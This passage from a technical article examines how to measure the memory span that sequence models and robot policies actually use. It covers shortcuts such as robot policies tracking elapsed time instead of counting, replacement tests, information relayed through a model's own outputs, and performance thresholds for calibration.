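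They then trained four language models with 1 billion parameters under identical conditions, one for each kind of layer. ESS dropped most clearly with softmax attention, followed by gated and then weighted linear attention. Plain linear attention had no visible drops. The first three models predicted ordinary text about equally well but differed considerably on *bigram recall*, which tests whether a model can use an earlier occurrence of a pair of tokens to predict the second token when the first appears again. The ranking on bigram recall closely matched the ranking by how clearly ESS dropped.

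With only one model of each kind, the match is suggestive at best. Parnichkun and colleagues also ranked the drops partly by the singular-value threshold at which they became visible: 0.01 for softmax attention, 0.1 for gated linear attention and 1 for weighted linear attention. Singular values depend on the overall scale of a layer's weights, so the same threshold can be strict for one architecture and loose for another.

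On synthetic recall with 128 pairs and a nominal state size of 128, plain linear attention answered nearly every query correctly, while gated linear attention answered almost none. On language, however, gated linear attention was better at recall. A layer whose state never fades is well suited to a short sequence in which any pair may come up again, but in ordinary text it also keeps everything from passages that no longer matter.

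## When is the task's lag not the span the model uses?

The span a model uses can differ from the task's lag, which a synthetic test treats as the correct span. The model can solve the task in a way its designer didn't foresee, use inputs the task doesn't need, or pass information along in short steps. It can also fail to learn the task, in which case the lag is no evidence of the span it uses.

### Reading the clock instead of counting

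Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found that robot policies designed to remember events track elapsed time instead. The policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and were tested only in simulation. In the PickXtimes task, the robot has to place a cube on a target between one and five times and then press a button. In SwingXtimes, it carries a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times. The scene looks much the same before every repetition, so the robot apparently has to remember how many it has done. The main policy keeps 32 images, spaced evenly over the episode so far, each stamped with its time step.

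Zhang and An made the robot hold still twice for five seconds, which changes nothing that the task depends on. They also changed the time stamps without pausing the robot. The table gives the number of successes in the same 50 episodes for each task.

| Condition | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 47 | 44 |
| Two pauses, recorded in memory | 16 | 10 |
| Two pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | 47 |
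| No pause, time stamps multiplied by 1.5 | 18 | 37 |
| No pause, time stamps multiplied by 0.5 | 24 | 20 |

When the pauses are hidden, the robot still stops, but the images from the pause don't enter its memory and the time stamps don't advance. The success rate recovers, so the interruption itself does little harm. With the pauses in memory, all 34 failures on PickXtimes and 36 of the 40 on SwingXtimes were early button presses, and no episode that needed two or more repetitions succeeded.

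Changing the time stamps shifted the failures in the direction expected of a policy that reads a clock. On PickXtimes, all 32 failures with the faster clock were early presses, while 23 of the 26 with the slower clock were extra repetitions. The evidence is weaker on SwingXtimes, where the drop with the faster clock could be due to chance.

The policy could learn this because its training demonstrations proceed at a steady pace. Zhang and An checked how well the time step alone predicts the number of completed repetitions. Its predictions were correct 89% of the time on PickXtimes and 80% on SwingXtimes, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the most common number. A policy that relies on the time step can therefore do well on a memory benchmark, as long as the pace stays steady.

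Suppose an experimenter uses this policy to test a measure of memory length. In ordinary runs of PickXtimes, the robot typically presses the button at step 279 if it needs one repetition and at step 579 if it needs three. By the later press, the first placement is about 300 or more steps back, so a policy that counts placements has to remember at least that far. But a policy that reads the clock could decide when to press from the timestamp on its newest image alone. A measure that returned a span near 0 would then be correct, and the experimenter would mark it wrong.

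Window ablation could produce the opposite mistake. If the experimenter deletes the old images but keeps the original stamps on the rest, a policy that reads the newest stamp still presses on time. If the stamps restart from zero, the policy behaves as if the episode had just begun. Zhang and An ran a similar test, in which they kept the images but replaced the stamps with those of a 150-step episode, about the length of one repetition. The policy continued too long in all 24 episodes that needed three or more repetitions. An ablation that restarted the stamps would therefore suggest that the policy needs nearly its whole history, as a policy that remembers every placement would.

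Zhang and An trained a policy without time stamps, but pauses still cut its success from 42 to 21 on PickXtimes and from 47 to 14 on SwingXtimes. Images from the pause fill some of the 32 places in memory, and the policy apparently treats those filled places as progress.

Varying the pace in training was a poor remedy here. Policies trained with frequent artificial pauses lost much of their ability to count. When the training pauses were fewer and shorter, success on these episodes stayed high without pauses, at 39 and 48, but real pauses still cut it to 19 and 12.

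Copy-k is much safer from this shortcut because its symbols are random and independent, so the time step doesn't help predict the answer. Experimenters can check other tasks as Zhang and An did, by fitting a simple predictor of the answer from the time step, or from any other cue the model might use, before training the model. If the predictor does better than chance, the task's lag isn't a safe reference value. The check can miss shortcuts that nobody thought to test.

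### Episode length is not retention

Benchmark designers face the same problem when they describe how much memory a task needs. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) present 90 robot tasks with time limits from 25 to 2,160 steps. They caution that episode length does not measure how long the robot must remember information, because it also includes time spent observing, waiting and moving.

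They instead calculate an *information gap*, the number of steps between the moment a cue disappears and the start of the phase in which the robot must act on it. The environment's timing fixes this gap for 70 of the tasks. The gap exceeds 16 steps, the longest fixed window of past images in any policy they surveyed, in 28 of those tasks. It is zero in another 15 because the robot may act as soon as the cue disappears, although it may have to remember the cue until it finishes. The gap is therefore a minimum for the task's lag, which also depends on how fast the robot works.

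Even a long gap doesn't prove that a policy remembers the cue. Cherepanov and colleagues note that a policy may get the same information from correlated observations or from what it does with its body, and that their timings don't rule out such shortcuts. Zhang and An found a likely example in BlinkCount, a task from an earlier version of the benchmark. A light blinks up to five times, and the robot must press a button the same number of times. The cue lasts longer when there are more blinks, so its length reveals the number. The policy succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes with the light visible and in 23 with it hidden. When Zhang and An made the cue last 50 steps regardless of the number of blinks, successes fell to 6.

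### Using more than the task needs

A model can solve Copy-3 by using the input at lag 3 and still respond to older inputs, so a measured span above 3 may be correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that some architectures have "slow modes", parts of the state that fade slowly and raise Temporal Range without improving the return. They leave causal checks of this to future work, so the measure may instead overestimate the span.

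Replacing inputs can separate the two explanations:

1. Run the model on a sequence and record its output.
2. Replace the input at one lag with a random one from the same source, run the model again and record how much the output changes.
3. Repeat this for every lag and for many sequences.
4. Average the lags, weighted by the size of the changes.

Call the result the replacement span. The gap between a measure's reading and the task's lag then splits into two parts:

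reading − k = (reading − replacement span) + (replacement span − k)

The difference between the reading and the replacement span is measurement error, and the difference between the replacement span and k is surplus use.

In the hand-built network with seven slots, replacing the digit at lag 3 moves 1 point from one digit's score to another's, and replacing the digit at lag 5 moves 0.1 points. The replacement span is therefore (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.1)/1.1 = 3.18. In a 32-step window, the published formula for Temporal Range gives 11.6, which is 8.6 steps above the task's lag of 3. Only 0.2 of those steps come from the network's use of the digit at lag 5.

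Replacement is also a measure, so relying on it to decide the question needs justification. On Copy-k, it gives the model only sequences of the kind used in training and records how the output changes, whereas a derivative can miss an input's effect when a unit is saturated.

Replacing one input at a time can miss an input the model uses if the same information also appears elsewhere. The experimenter should therefore also replace everything older than lag k at once. If the output never changes in many such trials, the model makes little or no use of those older inputs on this task. This test is harder to run in CartPole, where consecutive observations are correlated. Replacing an old observation with one from another game would make the pole appear to jump, and a response to that jump wouldn't show that the agent normally uses the old observation.

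A replacement test also can't detect a model's dependence on the number of inputs, because it keeps that number the same. For the robot policy without time stamps, Zhang and An replaced every image from the pause with the last image before it. Success stayed low, at 17 on PickXtimes and 13 on SwingXtimes, so the harm didn't depend on what those images showed. From this test alone, an experimenter might conclude that the policy ignored the images. But success recovered only when Zhang and An kept them out of memory altogether.

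### Passing information along

A model can also reach a distant input through a series of short steps. Suppose a two-layer transformer solves Copy-10. At every position, the lower layer copies the symbol from four steps back. The upper layer reads the lower layer's result from six steps back, which holds the symbol from ten steps back. Inspecting the attention in each layer would reveal lags of 4 and 6, but not 10. Effective state-size, measured layer by layer in the middle of a long sequence, would also be 4 and 6. But changing the input at lag 10 changes the output, so the model as a whole uses lag 10.

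A derivative or replacement test detects the output's dependence on an earlier input if it is applied to the whole model. In a linear recurrence, the state passes information only one step at a time, but the derivative of the output with respect to the input ten steps earlier includes all ten steps.

The relay can also run outside the model, through its own outputs. For example, an agent on Repeat First can keep repeating its last answer. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) notes that some tasks require the agent's previous action, which is then included in its observation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise describes agents with incomplete information as relying on past observations and actions.

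Suppose the inputs x(t) are zeros and ones, and the agent has to report how many ones have appeared so far. Its observation includes its previous answer, so it can use the rule

y(t) = y(t − 1) + x(t)

with y(0) = 0. Everything the agent needs is in its current observation, and a measure that differentiates the agent alone would correctly find a span of 0. But changing the first input from 0 to 1, and letting the agent run on from there, raises every later answer by 1. At step 101, all 101 inputs affect the answer equally, and their average lag is 50.

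One of the robot memories that Zhang and An tested, a written list of sub-goals, works in a similar way. A language model adds to the list using the current image, any demonstration video and the entries so far, so it can number the next repetition without seeing the earlier ones again. The policy using this memory succeeded in 46 of 50 PickXtimes episodes without a pause and 48 with two long pauses. It needs information from the start of the episode, but old images may have no direct effect on its latest decision.

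An experimenter can test whether a model carries information forward through its own answers by changing an early input and running the model twice. The model reads back the answers it gave before the change in the first run, and its new answers in the second. If the later outputs change only in the second run, the information travelled through the answers.

Both spans are correct, but they serve different purposes. An engineer who wants to shorten the agent's input history needs the direct span, and can delete old inputs as long as the agent still sees its previous answer. Someone who wants to know how old the information behind a decision can be needs the total span.

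An agent gains nothing on Copy-k by relaying information through its outputs. Each correct answer is a symbol from k steps earlier that the agent will never need again, and giving that answer leaves no room to record anything else. Tasks with a waiting period are more vulnerable, because a robot could point its arm at the right object while the cue is visible and keep it there instead of remembering the cue. Some of the tasks that Cherepanov and colleagues released freeze the robot's actions while it watches the cue or waits, which should prevent this.

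### Models that never learned the task

If a model does badly on Copy-k, as the agents trained on longer lags did, we don't know which inputs it ought to be using. A minimum level of performance would exclude such models, but the level should depend on how much error the experimenter will accept.

Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks one of n symbols at random. If its accuracy is a, the share of answers it knows is

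s = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Suppose also that the model uses only lag k when it knows the answer, and lags up to D steps away from k when it doesn't. If every answer carries the same total influence, the average lag is off by at most (1 − s)·D steps. To keep this error within one step, s must be at least 1 − 1/D. For Copy-3 in a 32-step window, lags run up to 31, so D is 28 and s must be at least 96.4%. With four symbols, the model's accuracy must then be at least 97.3%. For Copy-1, the minimum accuracy is 97.5%.

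These levels would exclude nearly all the agents trained by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. If the normalised return is the share of correct answers, only the GRU on Copy-1 clearly passes, and LEM on Copy-1 is borderline. No architecture would have two lags left to compare, so the experiment couldn't show whether the measure rises with the lag. Three of the sixteen agents would pass a cutoff of 0.9, but none of them was trained on a lag above 3.

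The score also has to come from episodes that need memory. In Zhang and An's experiments, a policy with no memory succeeded in 18 of 50 PickXtimes episodes. Across both counting tasks, it solved 30 of the 31 episodes that needed one repetition, but only 3 of the 69 that needed more. Pauses hardly affected it, but that isn't evidence of good memory, because it rarely succeeded when it had to count past one.

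Guessing can raise a score too. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a policy that sees only the current images on seven tasks where the robot picks one of several objects. It succeeded in 33 of 140 episodes. A robot that moves competently and chooses an object at random would be expected to succeed about 35 times. Random movements almost never succeed, so comparing the policy only with them would make its score look impressive.

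Choosing the threshold after seeing the results would let an experimenter keep the models that make a measure look good. Zhang and An fixed their threshold in advance. For BlinkCount, they required the policy to succeed at least 60% of the time and to score at least 30 percentage points higher than it did with the light hidden. It succeeded only 48% of the time, so they treat all their results on that benchmark as exploratory.

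Even a threshold fixed in advance makes the sample less representative. It favours short lags and architectures that are easy to train, and it may favour models with unusually clean influence profiles. Zhang and An also ran their policy on the 16 RoboMME tasks and decided beforehand not to interpret any task with fewer than 15 successes in 50 episodes. This excluded VideoRepick, which they describe as the task where memory matters most. On VideoRepick, the policy succeeded in 13 episodes when there was no pause, 15 when the pauses were hidden from memory and 5 when they were recorded, while a policy without memory never succeeded.

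People also want to measure memory length in models below the threshold. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, for example, propose using Temporal Range to diagnose agents that fail at tasks needing memory. A calibration test limited to successful models never checks the measure on such agents.
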